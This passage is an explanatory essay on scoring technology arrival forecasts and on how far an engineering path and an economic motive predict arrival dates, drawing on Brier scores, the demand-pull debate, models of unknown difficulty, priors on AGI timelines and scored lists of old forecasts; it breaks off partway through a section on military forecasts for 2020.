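# Engineering path, economic motivation and the reliability of technology arrival forecasts

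## What an arrival forecast claims and how it is scored

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines, materials and methods people will have, and when. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. An arrival forecast is a narrower prediction that a named technology will exist, be on sale or be widely used by a stated date. The forecast's horizon is the number of years from when it is made to that date.

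Enough of these dates have passed to check which forecasts came true and look for what they had in common. Two obvious candidates are that engineers already knew a route to building the device, and that somebody stood to gain enough from it to pay for the work.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Not even wrong*, compares two flying machines that both began as expensive toys. The Wright Flier could cover about 200 metres, and the Bell Rocket Belt, a rocket pack worn on the pilot's back, could stay up for 21 seconds. Nothing in principle stopped the Flier from getting much better, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so a half-hour flight would have needed nearly two tonnes of fuel, more than anyone can carry. Evans denies that the comparison rests on hindsight, because anyone could have done this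 calculation in 1962.

He draws two tests from it: why the device would get better, and why people would use it if it did become good and cheap. He rejects the usual substitutes. Saying that a device looks like a toy doesn't help predict whether it will succeed, and neither does replying that people laughed at the Wrights, since people have also laughed at many things that stayed useless.

### Path and motive

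Evans's first test concerns what may be called an engineering path, a sequence of steps from present devices to the target that someone can write down when the forecast is made, with each step based on known principles. His second concerns economic motivation, the return people expect from buyers or a state, which leads them to pay for development.

Both definitions are tied to the date of the forecast, so the evidence must date from then or earlier. The technology's later success is not evidence of a path or a motive. Evidence of a path consists of measurements, prototypes and calculations such as the fuel sum, and evidence of a motive consists of orders, budgets and the price of whatever the new device would replace.

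A missing engineering path is easy to confuse with a missing economic motive, because investors who see no path expect no return. A lack of spending may therefore only mean that the engineering looked hopeless. Evans's second test avoids this problem by assuming that the device is already good and cheap. The Rocket Belt plainly lacked an engineering path, but under this test, whether there was an economic motive to build it depends on how much a half-hour version would have been worth, and to whom.

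Each factor can be present or absent, which makes four combinations.

The microchip had both an engineering path, through solid-state physics and silicon manufacturing, and an economic motivation, because the need for small guidance systems on American missiles created a customer. The National Research Council observes that forecasting the semiconductor's future in its infancy required understanding both the technology and this military need.

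Hiram Maxim had a motive to build a flying machine in the late nineteenth century but no path to one. By his own account, which Evans retells, he had solved everything except the engine, because he could not build a steam engine with enough power for its weight. The internal combustion engine came later, but Maxim could not have planned for it, and hoping for an invention of unknown kind at an unknown date does not count as a path.

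Missile mail had an engineering path but no economic motivation. The World Economic Forum's *5 times people predicted the future and got it really wrong* (2019) describes how the US Navy and the postal service loaded 3,000 letters into a missile in 1959 and landed it about 160 kilometres away at a naval base in Florida. The test worked, but a missile could never carry enough mail to be worth firing.

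The nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner had neither an engineering path nor an economic motivation. No known principle offered a way to build a shielded reactor light enough to push around a living room, and the wall socket already supplied all the power a vacuum cleaner needed.

In practice, a path may exist but be very long. Evans notes that steady improvement in chips was bound to make pocket computers and virtual reality useful at some point, but in the 1980s and 1990s the practical advice from that roadmap was to work on something else for twenty years. A path may also stop short of the target, as Evans suggested in 2020 might have happened with self-driving cars. A list of steps yields a date only if someone can also estimate how fast people will complete them.

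Economic motive may be harder to judge from old documents than the engineering path. According to the National Research Council, early forecasters of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet misjudged the market because they did not imagine how falling prices would combine with network effects (each new user makes the network more valuable to the others). Someone looking for evidence of demand in papers from the time might well rate the motive as weak for all three, although they became some of the century's most successful technologies.

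### What counts as arrival

"Arrival" can mean at least four things: someone demonstrates a device, a complete system passes its tests, a firm offers it for sale, or a large part of the public uses it. The first and last of these can be decades apart. The Wrights flew in 1903, but the economist John Kay recalls that people still normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner in 1939; by 1969 they could cross in six hours by jet. A forecast made in 1900 that the aeroplane would arrive in 1920 would have been 17 years too late if arrival meant the first flight, but at least 19 years too early if it meant becoming the normal way to cross an ocean.

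People also quarrel over gaps of only a few months. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the predictions for 2009 that he had published a decade earlier, including a telephone that translates speech. He had been demonstrating a prototype since 2008 but could find no such product on sale as of June 2009. By December, several smartphones had such applications. A critic who looked in the spring and required a product would have called the prediction false. The essay also describes a dispute over how common a technology must be for a forecast to count as true. One critic marked as false Kurzweil's forecast of displays that project images directly onto the eye. Kurzweil replied that companies were making them and that he had predicted only that they would exist.

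Scorers therefore have to define what counts as arrival before they start. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. They used the technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale of maturity that runs from basic principles observed (1) to a system proven in use (9), and required at least level 8, which means a complete system has been built and qualified through tests. They also accepted a system that was on sale, or in operational use even as an experiment, in any technologically developed country. They did not require level 9 because proof in real missions depends on whether there is a war, and they wanted to keep politics out of the score.

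Other scorers judge arrival by adoption. Kott and Perconti report that each forecast in the forecasting project William Halal described in 2013 gave the year in which a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. They object to adoption as a measure because it mixes the maturity of a technology with the state of its market.

Their objection matters for comparing engineering path with economic motivation. Because adoption needs buyers, a scorer who requires it has written part of the economic motivation into the definition of success, and will tend to find that motivation matters. The engineering path is more likely to look decisive if the scorer requires only a qualified prototype. Neither choice is wrong, but results from the two are not directly comparable.

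### Four scoring rules

Once arrival is defined, the simplest scoring rule counts a forecast as true if the technology arrived by the stated date. The hit rate is the share of forecasts in a collection that count as true under the rule being used.

A second rule allows a window around the forecast date. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a window that grows with the horizon. According to Kott and Perconti, a forecast succeeded if the event fell within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year.

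Suppose someone forecast in 1990 that a device would arrive in 2000, and it went on sale in 2002. The forecast is a miss if the device had to arrive by the forecast date. It is a hit under the window rule, because the ten-year horizon gives a window from 1997 to 2003. If the device had gone on sale in 1995, the forecast would be a hit under the first rule but a miss under the window rule, because the device came too soon. The width of the window also depends on when the forecast was made. A forecast made in 1995 for 2000 has a window of only a year and a half each way, so a device that went on sale in 2002 would fall outside it.

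A forecast window needs a width fixed in advance. Kurzweil's scorecard for his own predictions has a category, "essentially correct", for those he considered only a few years from coming true. He reasoned that he had made the predictions for decades, not single years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces an earlier version of the scorecard, in which "10 years off" is a separate category. The argument about decades is partly fair, but "a few years" sets no exact limit, and Kurzweil himself decided which predictions fell within it.

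The third rule is partial credit. Kott and Perconti reasoned that a forecast may name a device with two functions, only one of which turns out to be wanted thirty years later. They let their assessors give 0 for not true at all, 0.20 to 0.25 for somewhat true, 0.50 for half true, 0.75 to 0.80 for mostly true and 1 for entirely true. One forecast was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, and six of the seven assessors who marked it gave it 0.50. The scoring rule can affect the result as much as the forecasts do. The same list had an average mark of 0.76, but it scored 0.81 when the measure was the share of statements at least half true, and 0.89 when it was the share that pointed to a promising line of research, which is no longer a measure of arrival.

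None of these rules accounts for how sure the forecaster was, so a cautious forecaster and a reckless one receive the same mark. Kott and Perconti had to discard expressions of uncertainty. Where an author had written that something was possible if research went well, they replaced it with a flat assertion that the technology would be available by 2020.

Probability scores keep the difference. The standard one comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. In the form now usual, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, one takes the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares the difference, and averages over all *N* forecasts:

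Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For a forecaster who gives a technology a 70% chance of arriving by its date:

- it arrives: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- it does not arrive: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Misstating the probability of an event worsens a forecaster's expected score. If the true chance is *p*, stating *f* gives an expected score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and claiming certainty gives 0.30.

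Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern figure. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, which is a useful baseline because it is the score for knowing only the base rate. A hit rate alone does not provide such a baseline, and 80% correct is a poor result if nine in ten of the listed technologies were safe bets.

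Probabilities also make it possible to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only half the times the stated chance was 80% or more. Brier pointed out that good calibration is not enough by itself. A forecaster who repeats the long-run average every day may be well calibrated but quite useless. The helpful forecasts are those near 0% or 100% that turn out right.

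### Early, late and missing

A forecast date can be too early or too late. Suppose two forecasters are each wrong by six years on average. The first is always six years too early, so a reader who knows of this bias can add six years and be right. The second is six years too early half the time and six years too late the other half, so the errors have a wide spread but no bias, and no such correction will help. Fye and colleagues found the second pattern in their collection, where forecasters were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate the time a development would take.

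However, an error in years cannot be calculated for a technology that has not yet arrived. Averaging only over completed cases leaves out the forecasts that may prove the most over-optimistic, so the average can understate the bias.

The wording of a forecast can help here. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) labels each predicted year either "by" or "not earlier than" and marks overly optimistic and overly pessimistic forecasts in different colours. He reserves another colour for "not earlier than" forecasts that were correct but may still have been too optimistic, because the technology did not appear for years after the date.

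The largest gap in most scoring is that it leaves out technologies nobody predicted, because the scorer starts from a list of predictions. In 1937 *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a report to the American government prepared under the sociologist William Ogburn, picked out thirteen inventions that deserved immediate study. They included television, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and the mechanical cotton picker, but not the jet engine, the electronic computer or nuclear power. Scoring only the thirteen can produce a respectable hit rate that does not count those three omissions.

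Kott and Perconti concede that their own study has this defect, and they consider it more serious than the vagueness of the old forecasts or the subjectivity of the assessors. They add that, for an army, failing to foresee a weapon is as serious as expecting one that never comes. The defect also lets forecasters raise their hit rates by naming only what is nearly certain. To count the omissions, a researcher would have to list the technologies in use in 2020 and search the literature of the 1990s for predictions of them.

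## Models of why path and money should affect the date

Economists have argued since the 1960s about what sets the timing and direction of invention. Supporters of technology push say it is new scientific and technical possibilities, which implies that a forecaster should study what engineers have learned to do. Supporters of demand pull say it is the wants of buyers, so a forecaster who agrees with them should study what people will pay for. The economists themselves were not trying to predict arrival dates.

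### Demand pull and its critics

The economist Jacob Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, argued for the role of demand in invention, using patent records from four American industries: railways, farming, paper making and oil refining. He accepted that every invention builds on earlier knowledge. But he thought this didn't explain why people take as long as they do to use that knowledge, or why they develop only some of the inventions it allows. He expected to find the answers mainly in costs and benefits.

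Schmookler's fullest data were for railways, where share prices, investment and patents rose and fell together for about a century. Share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. To test whether new inventions were attracting the investment, he checked which moved first. Patents usually began to rise or fall one to three years after investment did, but after allowing for the time the Patent Office took to grant them, he concluded that the two moved at about the same time.

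He then listed about 250 important railway inventions and, where a date was doubtful, chose the one that favoured invention coming first. Even so, the inventions did not consistently precede investment. Changes in the growth of railway output and employment generally preceded it by one to seven years, which suggested that railways invested when they were running short of capacity.

Schmookler reasoned that an improvement to a locomotive earns more when railways are buying more locomotives. An inventor with several half-finished ideas will work harder on the one for a product that is selling, and a firm that sets its research budget as a fixed share of sales will spend more on invention when sales rise. He found no obvious case in the four industries of a scientific discovery triggering an important invention, although many inventions in oil refining and paper making depended on advances in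 chemistry.

Schmookler's evidence covers only part of the forecasting problem. He excluded the fundamental inventions that establish an industry, which he said must come first and which, for railways, came almost entirely from abroad. Arrival forecasts are often about this kind of invention. He also counted patents, and knowing that railway patents will rise with railway investment is not enough to predict when a particular invention, such as the air brake, will appear. Elsewhere he wrote of "a chronic tendency of technology to lag behind demand", and a forecaster needs to know how long that lag will be.

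The link between demand and invention also looks weaker in a broader sample. Schmookler compared up to 23 industries and found that differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in the number of equipment patents. In *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, F. M. Scherer (1982) matched patents from 443 large American corporations to 245 manufacturing industries that might use them, and found that investment accounted for only 54% of the variation in equipment patents and at most 20% for patents on materials. In one version of Scherer's analysis, an industry with twice the investment had about 61% more equipment patents, whereas Schmookler found roughly twice as many.

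The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg replied to Schmookler in 1974 that inventions are not equally possible in every industry. He read Schmookler as assuming that, given the state of science, inventors could supply another invention at the same cost wherever buyers wanted one. But branches of science advance at different speeds, so some wants are cheap to satisfy and others cannot be satisfied at any price. Demand for a cure for infected wounds was strong for centuries before bacteriology made it possible to look for one, so demand cannot explain why the cure came when it did.

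Rosenberg concluded that measuring the role of knowledge requires studying failures. In a sample of only successes, the necessary knowledge was always available, so it cannot appear to make a difference.

Schmookler had a partial answer. Scherer explains that Schmookler's later work accepted that firms in chemicals and electronics had richer knowledge to draw on than firms elsewhere, but he thought this knowledge was so adaptable that demand still determined what firms would use it for. The disagreement is therefore about how far existing knowledge can be adapted. Demand may well determine whether electronics firms improve looms or cash registers first, but it can do little to advance a goal that requires knowledge nobody has.

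By the late 1970s, many studies of individual firms claimed to show that demand was the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed several of these studies and judged many of their findings invalid. Most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included other influences. In economics, demand means how much people will buy at each price, so a vague need with no price attached does not qualify. The studies also addressed different questions about different kinds of innovation, so their results did not support a single conclusion.

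AcaWiki's summary of *The influence of market demand upon innovation* lists further faults in the studies. Some selected their cases by outcome, some left out basic research, and some looked at how innovations spread instead of how people invented them. Demand matters more for commercial success than for invention, so studying the spread of innovations can overstate its role in invention. Scoring forecasts by adoption raises the same problem.

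Mowery and Rosenberg argued that demand pull and technology push are both crucial, and objected to studying only one. *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1994) later examined eight key studies and described the research as inconclusive.

In 1982, the economist Giovanni Dosi proposed a way to combine the two views. He argued that engineers in a field usually share a technological paradigm, an accepted set of problems, scientific principles and materials. Solving those problems produces a technical trajectory, a series of improvements in the qualities those engineers consider important. Semiconductor engineers, for instance, kept making silicon components smaller, faster and cheaper. Buyers, firms and states help decide which paradigm engineers adopt, but after that, its unsolved problems strongly influence what engineers try next.

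If Dosi is right, improvements along an existing trajectory should be easier to forecast than technologies that need a new paradigm, because only the improvements come in a rough order that a forecaster can follow. Spending affects how fast those improvements come.

### When the steps are known

Suppose that engineers can list the stages that remain, and that each stage must finish before the next begins. The arrival time is then the sum of the time each stage takes, plus any time the project spends waiting for money:

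arrival time = (*d*₁ + *w*₁) + (*d*₂ + *w*₂) + … + (*d*ₙ + *w*ₙ)

Here *d* is the working time for a stage and *w* is the wait for funds before it. Money can reduce *w* to zero, but it can usually shorten *d* only to some minimum. A project with a perfect engineering path but no funding has no arrival date, because one of its waits never ends.

The forecaster's error comes from adding up the most likely duration of each stage. In a five-stage project, for example, each stage might have an 80% chance of taking two years and a 20% chance of running into trouble and taking seven. Adding the most likely durations gives a forecast of ten years. But the average stage takes three years, so the project takes 15 years on average. The chance that all five stages go smoothly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

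This planner is too optimistic, but the possible error is fairly small. The project has a 94% chance of finishing within 20 years, because several stages are unlikely to run into trouble in the same project. The whole project is also easier to forecast, relative to its length, than a single stage. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is two years for a stage that averages three and about 4.5 years for a project that averages 15.

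The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt uses proofreading to make the same point. It is hard to say how long one page will take, but much easier to give a good estimate for a 100,000-word book, because quick and slow pages average out.

This averaging requires the delays to be independent. Suppose instead that the same weak alloy delays either all five stages or none of them. The project then has an 80% chance of taking ten years and a 20% chance of taking 35. The average is still 15 years, but the standard deviation rises from 4.5 years to ten.

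Real projects also return to earlier stages. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, criticise models that treat innovation as a smooth, linear process, and describe it as uncertain and somewhat disorderly. When a prototype fails its final test, for example, engineers may have to redesign a part they finished years earlier. The formula still holds if it includes the repeated stages, but the forecaster does not know how many there will be.

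It fails more seriously when nobody knows how to do one of the steps. Cotton-Barratt warns that a research question may divide neatly into smaller questions, one of which contains nearly all the difficulty. Progress on the others then helps little. The engine was the hard part of Hiram Maxim's flying machine.

### When the effort needed is unknown

Cotton-Barratt studies problems of unknown difficulty. He contrasts giving every child a laptop, which is expensive but has a cost that can be estimated, with building an economical fusion reactor, where people may not know even to within a factor of ten how much work remains. He assumes that each problem takes a fixed amount of effort, unknown to the forecaster, and that people solve it completely once they have put in that amount and not at all before.

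Someone who is ignorant of the scale has no reason to think that a difficulty between 10 and 100 units is more or less likely than one between 100 and 1,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore proposes a log-uniform prior as a rough approximation. A prior is a set of probabilities that someone holds before seeing the results, and a log-uniform one gives equal probability to each tenfold range of effort. If the difficulty lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, then the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* units is

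log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Every doubling of total effort therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 10 units to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second doubling takes a hundred times as much extra effort.

As an invented example, suppose that a technology requires between 10 and 10,000 units of effort, where a unit might be ten million dollars' worth of research. That span contains three tenfold ranges, each with a probability of one third. This assumes slightly more knowledge than Cotton-Barratt has in mind, since he suggests that a really ignorant forecaster should give no tenfold range more than 30%.

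Now suppose people have spent 100 units without success. This rules out the lowest step and leaves each of the other two with a probability of 50%. Doubling the total from 100 units to 200 covers 0.301 of a tenfold step, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301. The chance that this doubling succeeds is 0.301/2, or about 15%.

To turn effort into dates, a forecaster needs to know how fast spending will grow. The two remaining steps will take ten years if total effort grows tenfold every five years (about 58% a year), and 40 years if it grows tenfold every 20 years (about 12% a year). Under this model, the technology is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, so a forecast of the midpoint can be wrong by at most five years in the fast case and 20 in the slow one.

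Fast-growing funding has thus made the date four times more precise, although nobody has learned anything about the engineering, because people are moving through the possible difficulties more quickly.

This works only if spending keeps growing. A steady budget of 10 units a year would take 90 years to bring the total from 100 to 1,000, where the chance of success reaches 50%, and another 900 years to reach 10,000. In the fast case, annual spending must rise a hundredfold over the ten years. If it grows for five years and then stays level at about 460 units a year, the last tenfold step will take nearly 20 years instead of five.

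### Testing the range

The illustration depends heavily on the upper limit of 10,000 units. If the true limit is a million, four tenfold steps remain after the first 100 units. The chance that the next doubling succeeds then falls to about 7.5%, and the fast case takes 20 years to cover the range instead of 10.

The technology may also lie outside the range or be impossible. Suppose the forecaster initially gives this a 20% probability. After 100 units without success, the probability rises to 27%, because the failures have ruled out only the easier cases within the range. After 1,000 units it is 43%. Under fast growth, people will reach the end of the range in ten years, but there is a 27% chance they will do so without the technology. The narrow spread of dates applies only if the technology is within the range.

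The sharp upper limit also makes the model overconfident near the end of the range. After 5,000 units without success, it gives the next doubling a 100% chance of succeeding, only because the range ends at 10,000. Cotton-Barratt offers the log-uniform prior only as a local approximation and compares it with a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit. With a Pareto distribution, each doubling has the same chance of succeeding however many have failed. If that chance is 15%, as it was at first in the illustration, there is about a one-in-three chance that success takes more than ten years, which the log-uniform prior rules out.

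So the two distributions give the same prediction for the next doubling but different predictions for how long the search might last. A reader commenting on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution, and whether any set of solved problems could be used to check this. Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate the thickness of the tail from a broad class of solved problems. But using only solved problems would make the tail look too thin, because the hardest problems are still unsolved.

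In a sequel, Cotton-Barratt moves from single problems to whole areas, such as a research field or a series of improvements in an industry. An area offers many chances of success, so a forecaster may be able to predict roughly how many problems people will solve but not which ones. Schmookler's railway patents fit this description. Money may predict the number of inventions in an industry quite well but be little help in predicting the date of any particular one.

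An engineering path can supply the upper limit that the argument from money needs. Cotton-Barratt considers a case where people know a slow, repetitive method that would take 100,000 units of effort, but hope to find a quicker one. They may find it at any point, but the slow method caps the total effort required, and much of the probability lies close to that cap. Even a path that nobody prefers can therefore limit how late a technology arrives, provided someone would pay for it.

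Known work can also set a minimum for the effort required. If a device requires 1,000 units of routine construction in addition to solving an open problem, a project that doubles its effort from 100 to 200 units still has no chance of success, and the 15% in the illustration is wrong.

### Diminishing returns

In the models so far, a unit of effort produces the same progress however quickly people apply it. In practice, ten laboratories working at once will repeat some of one another's experiments, and they may all have to wait for the same result before they can go on. They also have to recruit people who know less about the problem than the first team did.

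Suppose that annual progress rises only with the square root of annual spending, so that four times the money buys twice the progress. Spending that grows tenfold every five years then produces progress that grows tenfold every ten. Combining this with the two upper limits gives the following times for covering the rest of the range:

| Assumptions | Spending grows tenfold every 5 years | Spending grows tenfold every 20 years |
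|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10,000 units, no diminishing returns | 10 years | 40 years |
| Limit of 1,000,000 units, no diminishing returns | 20 years | 80 years |
| Limit of 10,000 units, square-root returns | 20 years | 80 years |
| Limit of 1,000,000 units, square-root returns | 40 years | 160 years |

In every row, the range of dates is still a quarter as wide under fast growth as under slow growth. But with both the higher limit and diminishing returns, even fast growth gives a 40-year range, which is no narrower than the range for slow growth under the original assumptions.

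Some work takes a fixed time whatever the budget. If a regulator requires a material to survive ten years in salt water, more money will not shorten the test. Such a test delays arrival but may add little uncertainty about the date, since its length is known. The uncertainty comes from the chance that the material fails and the test has to start again.

### Counting attempts

Another way to forecast without a path is to treat past work as a series of failed attempts. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He sets aside what AI systems can already do and asks what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since the field began in 1956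 and that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. After *N* sunrises in a row, Laplace put the chance of another at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). The rule works as if the observer had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. Applied to 64 years of failure to build AGI, it gives a 1/66 chance that AGI arrives in the following year and about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2036.

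Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year. He instead uses a first-trial probability based on how often people have achieved comparably ambitious goals. His central value is 1 in 300 per year. In the version he favours, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(300 + *n*), which gives about a 4% chance of success by 2036.

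Under this rule, 64 years without success lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving soon. Someone would get a figure much below 5% for 2036 only if they had believed, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

In Davidson's model, spending affects the forecast through the definition of a trial. He first counts calendar years, which pass at the same rate whatever anyone spends. He then counts percentage increases in total researcher-years, and finally percentage increases in the computation used to develop the largest systems. His central estimates for 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. The estimates rise because he expected researchers and computation to grow quickly, so more trials fit into the same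 period.

The choice of unit changes the estimate almost fourfold, and the method provides no way to determine which unit is right. The first-trial probability matters even more. With calendar years, raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases the estimate for 2036 from 1% to 9%. Davidson combines several versions, giving a 10% initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimates a probability of about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He describes many of the inputs as highly subjective.

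Some readers doubted that the method means anything. One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report published by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2022, objected that research has no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability of success. Davidson had already argued that the trials need not be literally real, as long as the resulting probabilities for the total effort required are reasonable. This answers the complaint about trials, but the forecaster still needs a good reason for setting the first trial's probability of success at 1 in 300.

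Davidson also tried dividing AGI into several goals that researchers must reach in order. This lowered the chance of success in the first decades of the field but hardly changed the estimate for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many of the goals researchers had reached by 2020. Listing stages therefore does little to improve a forecast unless the forecaster knows which are finished.

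### Goals with many routes

All these models treat the technology as having a single difficulty. The essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that this makes people too pessimistic, because most goals have many possible routes and only one has to work. A fatal flaw in one design does not show that other designs will fail. People eventually flew using hot air, propellers, jets and rockets, without having to copy a bird's wing. The Manhattan Project simultaneously pursued several ways of making the material for the first atomic bombs because its leaders could not tell which would succeed.

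The arithmetic supports this argument if the routes are independent. If each route has a 30% chance of working by a certain date, the chance that at least one of *k* routes works by then is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 30% for one route, 76% for four and 94% for eight. With eight routes, a forecast that the technology will arrive by that date will usually be right, although a forecast that a particular route will work by then will usually be wrong.

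More routes always make arrival more likely, but a few extra ones can make it harder to forecast. With two routes the chance of arrival is 51%, so a forecaster can do little better than toss a coin. Extra routes make forecasting easier only when there are enough of them to push the chance close to 100%.

Dividing the money among several routes can make the first success come earlier and its date more predictable. Suppose four independent routes each need between 10 and 10,000 units, and people have divided their first 100 units equally, leaving 25 on each. If spending grows tenfold every 20 years, each route could take up to 52 more years, compared with 40 if all the money goes to one route. But the first success comes after about ten years on average, instead of 20 with a single route. The standard deviation of the date also falls, from about 11.5 years to 8.5.

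This gives forecasters a reason to describe a technology by what it does. "A machine that carries a person through the air" could be built in any way that works, while "a steam-powered aeroplane" specifies one approach. The fuel calculation for the Rocket Belt ruled out rocket packs but not other kinds of personal flying machine.

But Gwern's examples are mostly successes, and he chose them knowing how they had turned out. Rosenberg identified the same problem in studies of demand. Goals that had many routes and still failed would be a better test, and without them it is hard to say how often having several routes helps. Counting routes that nobody can yet describe is also a temptation, and a forecaster who can always appeal to another unknown route will never have a reason to predict failure, even though people often find unexpected ones.

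Gwern recognises two limits. A physical law may rule out the goal, in which case adding routes makes no difference, or every version of a technology may depend on the same difficult step. His example is two ways to produce a heavily edited human genome. Iterated embryo selection would breed many generations of cells in the laboratory. It requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, for which there is probably only one effective procedure. Genome synthesis would build the DNA from scratch, which chemists can do in several ways. He expected synthesis to arrive first, even though embryo selection had a considerable head start.

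A step that every design shares also limits the chance that any of them will succeed. Suppose eight designs for an electric aircraft all need a battery that does not yet exist and has a 30% chance of being ready by the forecast date. The chance that any of the aircraft will fly by then is at most 30%, and adding a ninth design that needs the same battery will not raise that limit.

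## Lists of old forecasts scored field by field

Rosenberg wanted studies of invention to include the failures. A published list of predictions includes them because failed forecasts stay on the list. Researchers have compared the hit rates of different fields on several old lists. A large difference could mean that one field had clearer engineering paths, or that buyers wanted its products more.

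### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel judge every item in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how the judging worked. Eight experts from universities and industry, each working alone, marked the forecasts on a five-point scale:

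- 1: a remarkable prediction that came true
- 2: a good prediction that came true
- 3: not yet true, but it might happen
- 4: wrong
- 5: so far off that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking

Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts passed. The four with the best marks were cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers with many applications. The four with the worst were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive ground-based missile defence.

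The Bell Labs summary of the study, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), names the nine fields that Albright compared: infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field.

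The pass mark had some odd effects. If seven judges gave a forecast 2 and the eighth gave it 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed, although those seven thought it had come true. If four judges gave it 1 and four gave it 3, the average was exactly 2 and it passed, although half of them thought it had not happened. A field whose successes impressed the judges therefore had an advantage, and computers may well have impressed people around 2000. Muehlhauser points out that averaging ranks of this kind is not strictly valid, though he guesses it made little difference to the overall result.

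The futurist Andy Hines, who had worked with Albright, scored the same hundred forecasts and got a similar total. He had already read Albright's result, so his scoring was not blind. He found that 49% had clearly come true by the end of the century and another 25% had come close. Giving full credit for the close ones would raise the hit rate to 74%.

Muehlhauser finds such a score hard to interpret for two main reasons. First, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were, so it is hard to say whether 45% was impressive. Second, many of the forecasts were ambiguous. The judges agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as the one about direct satellite broadcasts, and least about ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

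Muehlhauser is more confident that Kahn and Wiener were too sure of themselves. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. That statement can be read more mildly, but he finds support for reading it as high confidence in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they put at even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is five to one in favor, or about 83%, so they presumably gave everything on the first list a higher probability than that.

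If Kahn and Wiener had given each of their hundred forecasts a probability of exactly 83%, their Brier score would have been about 0.39, since 45% came true. That is much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by saying 50% every time. In computers and communication alone, where 80% came true, their score would have been about 0.16. Their high confidence was roughly right for computers, but they had the same confidence in their forecasts for every other field.

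Albright attributes the difference to trends. In 1967 it was easy to see that the technologies behind computing and communication had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper. He argues that greater capability makes more complex applications possible, while lower cost makes further innovation cheaper and lets more people contribute to it, which keeps the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for other technologies with similar trends.

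### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti found a similar difference in military technology. They took forecasts from five sources from the 1990s: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of a US Army planning project, and Ralph Peters's novel *The War in 2020*. They excluded forecasts about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, forecasts about purely naval or air systems, and any too vague to check, which left 81 statements.

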